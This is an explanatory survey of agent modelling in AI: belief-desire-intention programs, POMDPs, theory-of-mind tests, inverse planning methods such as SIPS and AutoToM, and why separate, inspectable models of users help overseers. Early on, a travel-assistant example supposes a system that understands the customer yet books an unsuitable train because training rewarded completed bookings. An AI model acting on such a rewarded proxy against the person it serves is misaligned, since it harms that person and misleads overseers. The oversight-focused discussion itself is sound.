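# Separate, inspectable models of other agents' goals and beliefs in AI systems

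## Modelling another agent: beliefs, goals and the case for a separate module

An AI system that works with people needs some representation of what those people want and believe. Researchers call building such representations agent modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines an agent model as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its current goal or its beliefs. The system usually uses this prediction to make its own decisions. The prediction could also help the people who oversee the system understand why it acted as it did, if they could inspect it.

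Suppose a woman asks an AI travel assistant to book her usual Friday train to Manchester. She wants to be at a family dinner at eight, but doesn't know that her usual train is cancelled that week because of engineering work. The assistant books the next train, which arrives at ten, and she misses the dinner. An overseer, a person or institution responsible for checking what the system does and why, now has to work out what went wrong.

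The system may have had the customer's goal wrong and represented her as wanting a cheap direct train. It may have had her goal right but her knowledge wrong, and assumed she had seen the cancellation notice and was asking for the next best option. Or it may have had both right and booked the late train anyway, for example because its training had rewarded completed bookings whether or not they suited the customer. The ticket is the same in every case, but the fix is different. If the system had her goal wrong, it should ask a clarifying question, and if it misjudged what she knew, it should warn her about the cancellation. If it had both right, better information about her would not help.

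### Beliefs, goals and intentions

In this literature, a belief is whatever an agent takes to be true, often written as a probability, such as a 90 per cent chance that the train is running. A goal, or desire, is what the agent is trying to bring about. A false belief is one that the agent acts on but the observer knows to be wrong. False beliefs are harder to model than true ones because the observer has to predict behaviour from a view of the world it does not share.

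Developmental psychologists examine this ability with the Sally–Anne test. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The child knows the marble is in the box, but the right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children got it right. Children under four mostly choose the box.

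A child who reasons through the problem keeps two records of the marble's location, one of where it is and one of where Sally thinks it is, and uses the second to predict what Sally will do. Her goal matters too, because if she had come back for her hat, her belief about the marble would predict very little. The simpler rule "people look where they last put things" gives the same answer without any record of beliefs. Leading language models now routinely pass the standard version, but that does not show how they do it.

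Intention is narrower than desire. A traveller may want both the cheapest ticket and dinner at eight, but she has an intention once she has settled on a particular train. Software usually separates the two with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme, which Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out in *BDI Agents*, using an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Their program has a component for beliefs, which it updates after each sensing action, and another for desires, which may be many and may conflict: land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01, keep the runway as busy as possible. A third component stores intentions, the course of action the program has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff include it because wind and traffic change while the program is still computing. If the program reconsidered everything at every change, it would spend its time deliberating, but if it never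 reconsidered, it would carry on with plans that no longer made sense. A stored intention lets it keep to a plan until a stated condition for dropping it is met. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) adds that the intentions an agent adopts must be consistent with one another, though its desires need not be.

BDI describes an agent's own states. To model another agent, a system needs a second set of beliefs, desires and intentions for that agent. The idea of attributing such states to others comes from the study of animals. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the capacity to impute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because the states can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach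 bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. They read this as a sign that she imputed both a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, while conceding that an animal might do as well by imputing the purpose alone and choosing what it would do itself. Game theorists had already studied the problem in competitive settings. In "fictitious play", which Brown described in 1951, each player models the other only by the frequencies of the other's past moves, without representing beliefs or goals. Chess programs mostly assumed a faultless opponent until researchers saw that a program could gain by exploiting a real player's limitations. According to Albrecht and Stone, that work gave the field its older name, opponent modelling.

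Much later work represents beliefs and goals with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a formal model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into AI. In Sally's case, the *state* is where the marble actually is, which is the box. An *observation* is information that reaches the agent. Sally saw the marble go into the basket, and nothing after that. Her *belief* is a probability for each possible state, worked out from her observations so far. If she allows one chance in twenty that somebody has moved the marble to the box, her belief is 0.95 for the basket and 0.05 for the box. An *action* is what she does next, and the *reward* is a number for how good the result is for her,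 here 1 for finding the marble and 0 for opening the wrong container. Looking in the basket has an expected reward of 0.95, against 0.05 for the box, so if she plans well, she looks in the basket. Finding it empty is a new observation, so she shifts her belief to the box and uses it to choose her next action.

One system can use the formalism twice. The travel assistant faces its own POMDP, in which the customer's goal is part of the hidden state; *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists spoken dialogue systems among the applications. Within that problem, the assistant may model the customer as another POMDP. For a related class of agents, *Active Inference* (2026) matches the agent's probabilities over hidden states to beliefs in everyday psychology, and its preferences over what it will observe to desires. The paper calls such agents transparent because every variable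 has a defined role. That description is fair for an agent whose designer wrote the equations, but when applied to a person the equations are a hypothesis. The woman with the train ticket may not use a table of probabilities or maximise anything, and the model is useful only to the extent that it predicts what she does.

### What "separate" can mean

The simplest kind of separate module is a program with named variables. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program may store beliefs in a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, and an overseer can look up an entry such as "customer knows about cancellation: no". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) assigns executive decisions to BDI agents partly because they are explicit and relatively easy to inspect, and uses neural networks for narrower jobs such as classifying images. *Contrastive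 explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds on earlier work in which such agents answer "Why did you do action X?" in terms of beliefs and desires. Agents built around language models can use the same structure. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs to memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. A single neural network has no such entry to look up. If it represents the customer's ignorance at all, it does so as a pattern across many numbers that also carry other information.

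A sub-network with its own output is separate in a weaker sense. The common method, described by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, is to train a dedicated module on an extra objective, often to reconstruct or predict the other agent's behaviour, and pass its output to the network that chooses actions. ToMnet, a network that learns to predict agents from their past behaviour, is a well-known related design. The module's output is usually an embedding, a list of numbers with no built-in meaning for each one. An overseer knows where information about the other agent leaves the module and can log or replace it, which an undivided network does not allow, but still has to work out what the numbers mean. Some earlier designs avoided this problem by assuming that the other agent always pursues one goal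 from a fixed list, so that the module only had to pick an item. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that many environments offer no such list.

Separation can also mean a labelled slot in a world model, the part of a system that predicts how the world will change. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research programme from Meta, proposes a "mental world model" alongside the physical one, with components for the user's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. Each person in a scene would have a set of text descriptions covering, among other things, their attention, long-term goals and beliefs about what other people believe. One intended use is a dialogue version of Sally's situation, in which one speaker is mistaken about where an object is, another knows, and the model has to predict what the mistaken speaker will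 do. A world model without such slots might also predict that Sally walks to the basket, but it would have no place where an overseer could find her belief.

Networks can pick up information about other agents without a separate module for modelling them. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to make soup with a partner in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen. Partners varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The network could assign the partner to either job, and its only training signal was the task reward. The researchers then recovered the partner's speeds from the network's memory using probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations. The probes did no better at the start of an episode than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as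 the network processed more of the partner's behaviour. They did significantly worse on networks trained without the ability to assign jobs. Speed is a much simpler property than a false belief, so the experiment leaves open whether representations of beliefs would emerge as readily.

### The case for building it separately

That result weakens the argument that a system needs a dedicated module to model others. Evidence from the human brain is also inconclusive. Some psychologists hold that people have a specialised theory-of-mind module, but Cuzzolin (2026) notes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that researchers still dispute whether the brain contains specialised structures for theory of mind. Oversight provides a better argument for a separate module.

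*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that tools for understanding and manipulating an advanced system's whole world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the system's plans and values stayed opaque. People could see what the system knows, add or remove concepts, and run counterfactuals. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it.

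The same operations also apply to a single customer. In the travel case, the overseer could read the entry for the customer's goal, find "cheap direct train" and correct it to "arrive before eight" without changing the rest of the system. The overseer could also change "knows about cancellation" from yes to no and rerun the request to see whether the assistant now books something else or sends a warning. The company could remove the module, either to learn what it contributes or because it should not keep such a profile.

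The essay also predicts that capable systems will develop a unified world model unprompted, because planners and other components all need to look things up in it and so need its contents in a stable format. It acknowledges that evidence from existing models suggests otherwise, citing ROME, an early technique for editing facts in language models. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model would place the Tower in Rome when asked about the Tower, but would not mention it when asked about Rome. If a system stored its view of a customer in that scattered way, an overseer could correct one copy and leave others in use. Anyone who wants the overseer's corrections to take full effect therefore has a reason to design the separation in rather than wait for it to appear.

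A system may include a separate model of another agent that its other components don't use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes routing all of a system's information through the component that makes and explains decisions, because behaviour that arises elsewhere will be hard to explain. An overseer can learn little about a booking from even a clear customer model if the booking component uses another source.

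### Accuracy, labels and faithfulness

An overseer who inspects an agent model therefore needs to check whether it describes the person correctly (accuracy), whether its variables represent what their names suggest (correct labelling), and whether the system acts on it (faithfulness). A module can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

Inferences about another agent's mental states are hard to check because there is usually no record of the true states to compare them with. Premack and Woodruff set aside the accuracy of Sarah's inferences as too difficult to study for the time being. Cuzzolin similarly argues that, for machines in realistic settings, nobody can supply "true" mental states as training data, and that such states may not exist in a form anyone could write down. Builders mostly train on behaviour instead. One way round the problem is to use artificial opponents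 whose beliefs are recorded. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek, a two-choice game in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider wins by avoiding it. Some of the opponents were programs that stored an explicit probability for what the model would do next.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was poor at inferring that probability from the history of play. Its reports had a mean squared error of 0.027, whereas always answering "50 per cent" would have given an error of 0.013. In a separate test on six matches, Xie and colleagues gave the model the opponent's correct belief, and the share of its 54 decisions that matched the best available move rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent. The samples are small, but the model was much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one.

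A variable labelled "goal" may not represent a goal, because training can fill it with anything that helps prediction, such as a customer's usual spending or a mixture of what she wants and what she knows. Behaviour often fits several explanations. A woman who boards a late train may want that train or may not know it is late, and a module that confuses the two can still predict that she boards it. If she did not know, an overseer who reads "goal: late train" would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the model predicts well.

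Faithfulness concerns whether the module's contents affect the action. In one of their set-ups, Xie and colleagues asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its predicted next move and the best reply before choosing a move. The models could draw on this text when choosing, but Xie and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the stated prediction caused the choice. The text could be correct, and correctly labelled, even if a different part of the network produced the move.

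In the travel case, what the woman wanted and what the assistant represented her as wanting are different facts that need different evidence. The overseer can establish what she wanted only from evidence about her, such as her own answer or what she had told her family. She cannot report on what the assistant represented, so the overseer has to inspect the software for that. To find out why the assistant booked that train, the overseer has to change the entry for her goal and run the request again. If the assistant books the ten o'clock arrival whatever the entry contains, the entry did not determine the booking.

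## Inferring beliefs and goals by inverting a planner

One way to fill in the entry for a person's goal, so that an overseer can check it, is to use a planner, a program that takes a goal and a belief and works out what to do. An observer who has seen only the person's behaviour can run the planner on each combination of goal and belief from a list, and give more weight to the combinations that would have led to that behaviour. Researchers call this inverse planning. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision, which works back from an image to a scene, the reverse of computer graphics. Inverse planning works back from an action to the mental states behind it.

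### From mental states to actions

The planner and the assumptions around it make up a forward model, which predicts actions from mental states. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete forward model. It begins with a prior over goals, which is the probability of each goal before the person has done anything. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from written descriptions, gives nearby goals a higher prior probability than distant ones.

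The forward model also needs a rule for how the agent revises its beliefs after each observation, as Sally does when she finds her basket empty. The modeller therefore has to specify what the agent can see from each position.

Finally, the model turns a belief and a goal into an action. Most researchers use the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ):

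P(a | b, g) = exp(β · Q(a, b, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, b, g))

Here a is the action, b the belief and g the goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ available to the agent. Q is the value the agent expects, given its beliefs, from taking the action and planning well afterwards. (Ying and colleagues define Q as a cost, so their formula has a minus sign.) β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. For Sally, Q was 0.95 for looking in the basket and 0.05 for looking in the box, so she goes to the basket 71 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 99 per cent with β = 5. The marble is in the box in both cases, but the model predicts that she will usually look in the basket because Q depends on her belief.

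### Working back from a walk past a café

Bayes' rule turns the forward model round. It gives a joint posterior, a probability for each combination of goal and beliefs after the observer has seen the actions:

P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(g) · P(b₀) · ∏ₜ P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ) · P(aₜ | bₜ, g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every combination, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. P(g) is the prior for the goal, and P(b₀) is the prior for the starting belief. For each step t, the observer multiplies by the probability of the new belief given the old belief and the observation oₜ, then by the probability of the action taken.

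Suppose a woman walks past a café to a tea house. Before the walk, the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to her wanting coffee and 0.2 to her wanting tea. Whichever drink she wants, the observer assigns a probability of 0.2 to her thinking the café is closed. If she wants coffee and thinks the café is open, she would walk past it with a probability of only 0.1. In the other three cases, the probability is 0.9. If her only options are walking on and going in, the softmax rule gives these probabilities when β times the difference in value between the options is about 2.2.

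| She wants | She thinks the café is | Prior | Probability of the walk | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Open | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| Coffee | Closed | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.371 |
| Tea | Open | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.371 |
| Tea | Closed | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.093 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.388 | 1.000 |

An overseer can add the two coffee rows of this table to see that the probability that she wants coffee has fallen from 0.8 to 0.54, and add the two "closed" rows to see that the probability that she thinks the café is closed has risen from 0.2 to 0.46. Two explanations are equally likely, at 0.371 each: she wants coffee and thinks the café is closed, or she wants tea and thinks it is open. If the café is open, a helpful assistant would tell her so in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

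The overseer needs the joint table for this, because separate summaries of goals and beliefs would mislead. The most likely goal is coffee (0.54), and the most likely belief is that the café is open (also 0.54). But the combination, in which the woman wants coffee, thinks she can get it and still walks past, has a probability of only 0.165.

Watching her take the same walk again with the same goal and belief would not break the tie, since both rows would be multiplied by 0.9 again. Nor would a higher β. But if she passed a lit "open" sign before she reached the door, and the observer was sure she had read it, the "closed" rows would drop out and the probability that she wants tea would rise to 0.69. The tie also depends on the priors. If the observer had started with a probability of 0.3 that she thought the café was closed, the mistaken coffee drinker would lead by 0.48 to 0.28 on the same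 evidence. Other researchers have proved a far more general limit on what behaviour can reveal about preferences, which a later section explains.

### Mazes and food trucks

Psychologists developed these models to explain how people understand one another, so they tested them against human judgements. In the maze study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving towards one of three goals, A, B or C, and told them each dot was an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings took account of routes the alien had not used. When the alien went round a wall that had a gap, participants thought B less likely than when the wall was solid, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

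A version of the model in which the alien kept one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version in which the alien could change goals reached 0.97. A simple rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, because on most paths it gave similar answers to the changing-goal version. The differences were larger when another 16 people judged the alien's goal at an earlier point on its path. The correlations were then 0.95 for changing goals, 0.91 for the latest-move rule and 0.57 for a fixed goal.

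In a third experiment, 23 people watched an alien take up to four routes and then judged which of two paths it would follow from a new starting point. If the alien had repeatedly detoured through the same spot, people expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgments. The changing-goal model and the latest-move rule reached only 0.54, because they treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal. The fixed-goal model's predictions were uncorrelated with people's judgments. No single definition of a goal worked best in all three experiments.

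The models assumed that the aliens could see the whole maze, so there were no false beliefs to infer. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption. In its best-known scenario, a hungry student leaves an office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spaces for trucks. The student can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

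The first experiment asked 16 people to rate the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The researchers had generated 78 but left out five in which the path made no sense for a rational agent. In the second experiment, 176 participants knew which food carts the agent preferred and had to work out where the carts were from the agent's path in 19 scenarios. Two of the three carts could also be closed, which made 24 possible arrangements.

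Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the agent already knows where everything is, and NoCost assumes that the agent doesn't care how far it walks. MotionHeuristic converts movements directly into ratings without representing mental states, using 10 weights fitted to the data in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements on scenarios not used for fitting.

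| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief is worse at inferring desires as well as beliefs. A model that cannot represent the student's mistake explains the walk around the building poorly, so it infers the wrong desires. This result is the study's best evidence for inferring beliefs and desires together.

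In the belief column, MotionHeuristic matched the full model without representing any beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as "checks the far space, then comes back", and the full model's high score for desires came nearly all from telling the types apart. Within a type, its predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings.

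These figures measure agreement with human observers and give little evidence of whether the observers were right. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no real favourite food to check their judgements against. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rationally others act. If so, a model could reproduce human judgements perfectly and still be wrong about the person being judged. To find out whether a model infers goals correctly, an overseer needs to test it on people whose goals are already known.

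### Planning once for every hypothesis

The café table has four rows, but if a person could be right or wrong about ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,024 possible beliefs, and with 20 possible goals the table would have 20,480 rows. The observer has to plan for each row, because the softmax rule uses a value for each action under that goal and belief. Finding the best plan in a partially observable problem is intractable in general, though approximate solvers can handle some problems with millions of states.

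*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured the computing time for goal inference in a maze of about 100,000 states, where an agent uses keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. A standard method that computes a complete plan for every goal in advance needed 3,326 seconds (about 55 minutes) before it could process the agent's first move. Even then, the calculation had not converged, and its inferences about the goal were no better than chance.

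An observer who assumes that people plan perfectly has to find the perfect plan for every goal. The revised model needs less computation because its agent plans as real people do, looking some way ahead, acting, and then thinking again. The agent has a random search budget, which limits how many states it examines before it stops. It searches towards its goal, usually but not always exploring the most promising state next. It then carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

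The sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) algorithm updates its guesses about an agent's goal and plan as the agent acts. Each guess consists of one goal and one partial plan. After each observed move, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out, then gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It can also revive a dropped goal if the agent now seems to be heading for it.

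In the gem maze, SIPS needed 3.3 seconds to start. Three-quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the standard method. In a computer-security problem with 20 possible attacks, SIPS scored 87 per cent and the standard method 5 per cent. The standard method did better in a taxi-driving problem with only 125 states, where it could compute everything and scored 92 per cent to SIPS's 67.

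### People who plan badly

The revised model also explains mistakes better. In one maze, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and then cannot get the gem. This path is hard to explain if the agent is assumed to plan well, but SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem and did not look far enough ahead. In another maze, the agent walks past a key it needs and later goes back for it. The standard method was given the observed paths in advance so that its plans could reach the goals. It kept favouring the yellow gem after the agent had turned back, because undoing an earlier move is a fairly likely slip under the softmax rule. SIPS treated the return as part of a new plan and switched to the blue gem, as human observers did. Over ten paths judged by eight people, the correlation with human judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the standard method.

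Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on 30 paths from each of five people. Three-quarters of the way through a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem mazes and 73 per cent of a set of word puzzles with five possible answers. The sample is small and the two games are simple, but unlike the food-truck ratings, this test compares the inferences with goals that real people had.

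This matters for an assistant because people often fail to get what they want, as when the woman missed the family dinner she wanted to attend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should not take a failure as evidence that the person never had the goal.

Limited foresight is only one kind of mistake. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* notes that the softmax rule can account for unsystematic errors but not systematic ones. For example, a traveller who always underestimates how long it takes to reach the station will repeatedly arrive too late for the intended train. A model that treats all errors as random may infer that the traveller prefers later trains. To avoid this, the modeller has to know about the habit and include it in the model.

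SIPS also needs a finite list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes that requirement by generating candidate goals from the observed behaviour. In a game where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, the program sees an "i" on top of an "n" and proposes "pink". It then simulates planning towards that word to check how well that goal explains the moves. The program doesn't have to test every word in the dictionary, but it can miss the right one if nothing in the early moves suggests it.

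### Agents who model each other

So far, the person has not taken the observer into account. But the woman outside the café might know that a friend is watching, and walk past because she has told the friend she is giving up coffee. To explain why she walked past, an observer needs a model of her that includes her model of the friend.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the POMDP to such cases. In their interactive POMDP the agent has beliefs about the world and also about a model of the other agent, including that agent's own beliefs and preferences. Since the other agent may be modelling the first in return, the definition has to stop somewhere. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, write the levels compactly:

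Level 0: the agent has beliefs about s

Level ℓ: the agent has beliefs about (s, the other agent's belief at level ℓ − 1, the other agent's goal)

Here s is the physical state. At level 0, the woman thinks only about whether the café is open. At level 1, her friend thinks about the café and about a level-0 woman, and infers from her route that she wants tea or thinks the café is shut. At level 2, she considers what her friend will infer when choosing her route. The food-truck model stops at level 1, where an observer watches an agent who does not think about observers.

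Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game to show the benefit of modelling another agent. A player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100) and the other a prize (+10). Listening scores −1, and the player hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time, so it is worth listening more than once. A second player may open a door at any time, and the game then places the tiger at random again, which makes earlier growls worthless. A first player who treats the second as noise must give every old growl less weight, but one who models the second and also listens for creaking doors can take the absence of a creak as a sign that the old growls are still good evidence.

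The computation required rises steeply with the number of levels. If an agent considers M possible models of the other at each level, solving the problem at level ℓ means solving on the order of M^ℓ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and about a thousand at level 3. The problem is undecidable over an unlimited number of steps, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, though this is also true of ordinary POMDPs. Stopping at a fixed level makes approximate solutions possible, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that the agent may then fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does.

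Several papers try to reduce this computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) tracks a sample of possibilities at each level instead of all of them. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of levels, so the paper suggests using fewer at the deeper levels, which probably affect the decision less. If each level had half as many samples as the one above, the total would never exceed twice the number at the top. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses computation that grows only in proportion to the number of levels, but it predicts the other agent with a simpler model in which that agent sees the true state of the world. An overseer therefore couldn't use that model to detect the agent's false beliefs about the state.

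Jha and colleagues use a neural network to choose which hypotheses to test. In their main experiment, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks side by side, and Bob wants to help or hinder her without knowing which two. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, so an exact observer must consider 90 combinations. The network proposes a few likely goals for Alice, and a planner then calculates how well each explains what happened. Testing six combinations gave nearly the same accuracy as testing all 90, even though the network alone identified Alice's goal only about 17 per cent of the time. The planner corrects poor suggestions as long as the right goal is among those proposed. However, the test episodes came from the same kind of planner that the method inverts, so the experiment shows that the method saves computation but not how well it would work on people.

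### What an overseer can read and what the modeller supplies

An inverse-planning module is inspectable by design. An overseer can list every goal and belief it considers, with the probability of each before and after the evidence, and can change a prior and rerun the inference. The overseer can also find the action that determined the result. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply the action probabilities and compares two explanations by adding one term per step, so a large term marks an action that strongly favoured one explanation.

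The labels on the model's variables are also more trustworthy than the labels on a trained network's outputs, because the variable called "belief" changes when the agent observes something and affects behaviour only through the planner.

Whether a system acts on the module's contents depends on how the designer connects the module to the rest of the system. Ying and colleagues built a player for a treasure-hunting game that uses the module's inferences directly. At each turn, it can watch a better-informed player for a small penalty or move for a larger one. It infers what the other player is probably looking for, and watches only if the expected information is worth the penalty. The number of turns it spent watching had a correlation of 0.83 with the choices of human players, from 222 recruits. When the researchers replaced the inferred goal with the assumption that both players wanted the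 same treasure, the program played differently, and the average number of steps per game rose from 37 to 44.

The modeller supplies much of the model's content. For the mazes, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum chose the possible goals, the penalty for each move and the rule that every move succeeds. For the food trucks, the researchers also supplied the possible arrangements of trucks, a map of what the student could see from each point and roughly equal starting probabilities for the different beliefs and desires. They set β to the value that made the model best match the participants' ratings. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) note that researchers often have to define the possible mental states by hand, which makes these models hard to use outside very restricted settings. They have a language model propose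 the states instead.

A missing hypothesis is hard to notice. If the woman went to the tea house to meet a friend and did not care what she drank, no row of the café table would describe her. The posteriors would still add up to one, and the overseer would still see a tie between a mistaken coffee drinker and a tea drinker.

The maze study suggests two warning signs, one of which is a low β, meaning that the model treats the agent as erratic. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best with β at 0.5, while the models that allowed changes of mind or stops on the way did best at 2.0 and 2.5. The fixed-goal model needed a lower value because it could explain a detour only as erratic behavior. If a module gives a customer an unusually low β, an overseer might therefore check whether the customer has a goal that is not on the module's list.

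The other sign is the total probability that a model assigns to the observed behaviour, which is 0.388 in the café example. In the third maze experiment, the model that allowed for stops assigned the aliens' paths a far higher probability than the fixed-goal model did, so the behaviour alone was enough to tell which list of goals was better. An overseer can compare lists of a customer's possible goals in the same way, but only lists that somebody has already written.

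## Inverse planning with language models filling in the pieces

To build the café table, somebody had to decide to infer the woman's drink and her belief about the café, list the possible values of each, and estimate how likely she was to walk past for each combination. Nobody can do this by hand for every customer of a travel company, so several research groups have given parts of the job to a language model and still use Bayes' rule to combine the results.

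These systems differ in how much they leave to the language model. LIMP, an early system by Shi and colleagues, uses a language model to help with the inference and writes its variables in ordinary language, but its designers fixed what the variables could be about. A goal is always to find an object, and a belief is always about where in a home that object is, so LIMP cannot represent a customer's goal of being at dinner by eight. Later systems also let the language model help choose the variables.

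### AutoToM on one question

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads a story and answers a question about a character's mental state. In one test story, a florist named Kavya wants to make a bouquet and has seen a batch of roses that look fresh. Without her knowledge, a monkey gets into the shop and chews the petals. Kavya then starts arranging the roses. The program has to answer whether she believes they are fresh or damaged.

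The language model first extracts the observable facts, here the damaged roses and what Kavya does. It then picks from five variables: state, observation, belief, action and goal. For Kavya it picked state, observation and belief. The five variables and the permitted links between them allow 30 models for each time step, so AutoToM only selects among structures that cognitive scientists already use.

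Next, the language model proposes a few values for each hidden variable. For Kavya's belief, these are "fresh" and "damaged". For her observation, they might be that she notices the damage or doesn't. AutoToM drops any value that the language model rates as very unlikely given the facts.

AutoToM then uses the language model to estimate a probability for each remaining link. For instance, it sends a prompt containing Kavya's previous belief, what she observed and a statement of her current belief, and asks whether the statement is (A) likely or (B) unlikely. The language model's probability of answering "A" becomes the probability in Bayes' rule. AutoToM multiplies these probabilities for each combination of values and adds up the combinations that share an answer, just as an overseer could add the two coffee rows of the café table. With the first choice of variables, "fresh" and "damaged"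 each had a probability of 0.50.

AutoToM now has to decide whether to stop. It gives each model a utility:

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the posterior, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The first model of Kavya has two hidden variables and leaves two answers tied, so its utility is U = −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. The threshold for stopping is −0.693, so a tie between two answers never passes. AutoToM therefore tries adding the variables it left out and keeps those that raise the utility. For Kavya, it added her action and her goal. These help because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet and knows that something has chewed the petals would be unlikely to start arranging the flowers. In a similar story, a barista's colleague secretly swaps oat milk for almond milk, and revising the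 model raised the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9.

If extra variables don't help enough, AutoToM considers earlier steps. It begins with the last step because that is often the most informative. In one video, a man called Mark opens the stove and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether, assuming he wants a salmon, he thinks it is in the microwave. The record has 23 steps, but AutoToM gives "yes" a probability of 0.998 from the last one alone, so it doesn't consider the earlier ones.

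AutoToM answered 82.4 per cent of questions correctly across five benchmarks. GPT-4o, the language model it uses, scored 63.4 per cent when asked directly. The best reasoning model in the comparison, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 74.2 per cent. AutoToM improved on GPT-4o's score by only about four points on BigToM, the source of Kavya's story, but by 39 points on MMToM-QA, where the questions are about videos of people searching a simulated home and the record of events is long.

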